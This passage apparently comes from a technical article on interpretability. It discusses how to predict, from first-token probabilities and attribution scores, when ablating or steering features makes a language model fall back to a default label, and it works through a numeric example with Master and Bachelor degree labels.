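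One of these audits covers 200 descriptions and costs under $20 in fees for the outside models, or about nine cents per description.

### Predicting a fallback before generating text

Some warning signs are available before an altered model writes anything. A single pass gives the probability of every possible first word, which is enough to compare a label's probability with its default. *How Confident Is the First Token?* (2026) tested a score of this kind on Qwen 2.5. Accounting for the default consistently separated right answers from wrong ones better than entropy alone did. That model was unaltered, so the result supports the measurement but doesn't show that it can detect a fallback after ablation.

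Predicting the effect of an intervention in advance is harder. Torop and colleagues' test identified most inverted steering directions. Khemais's certificate missed most of the collapses in small networks, so the lack of a certificate is only weak evidence that a network won't collapse.

Attribution scores also suggest which answers an ablation will change. Suppose "Master" leads "Bachelor" by 1.1 on a logarithmic scale, and the features chosen for removal contribute 1.5 to that lead. "Bachelor" should win by 0.4 after the ablation. Repeating this calculation for every job would give a list of the answers most likely to change and show whether they would all change to the same label.

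Such a forecast could be badly wrong when engineers remove thousands of features at once, because the features interact. Shan and Mueller's task would be a good test of it. Their scores cover only the answer the model gave, so the test would require calculating a second set for "Bachelor", then comparing the predicted changes with the actual ones across all 328 answers.
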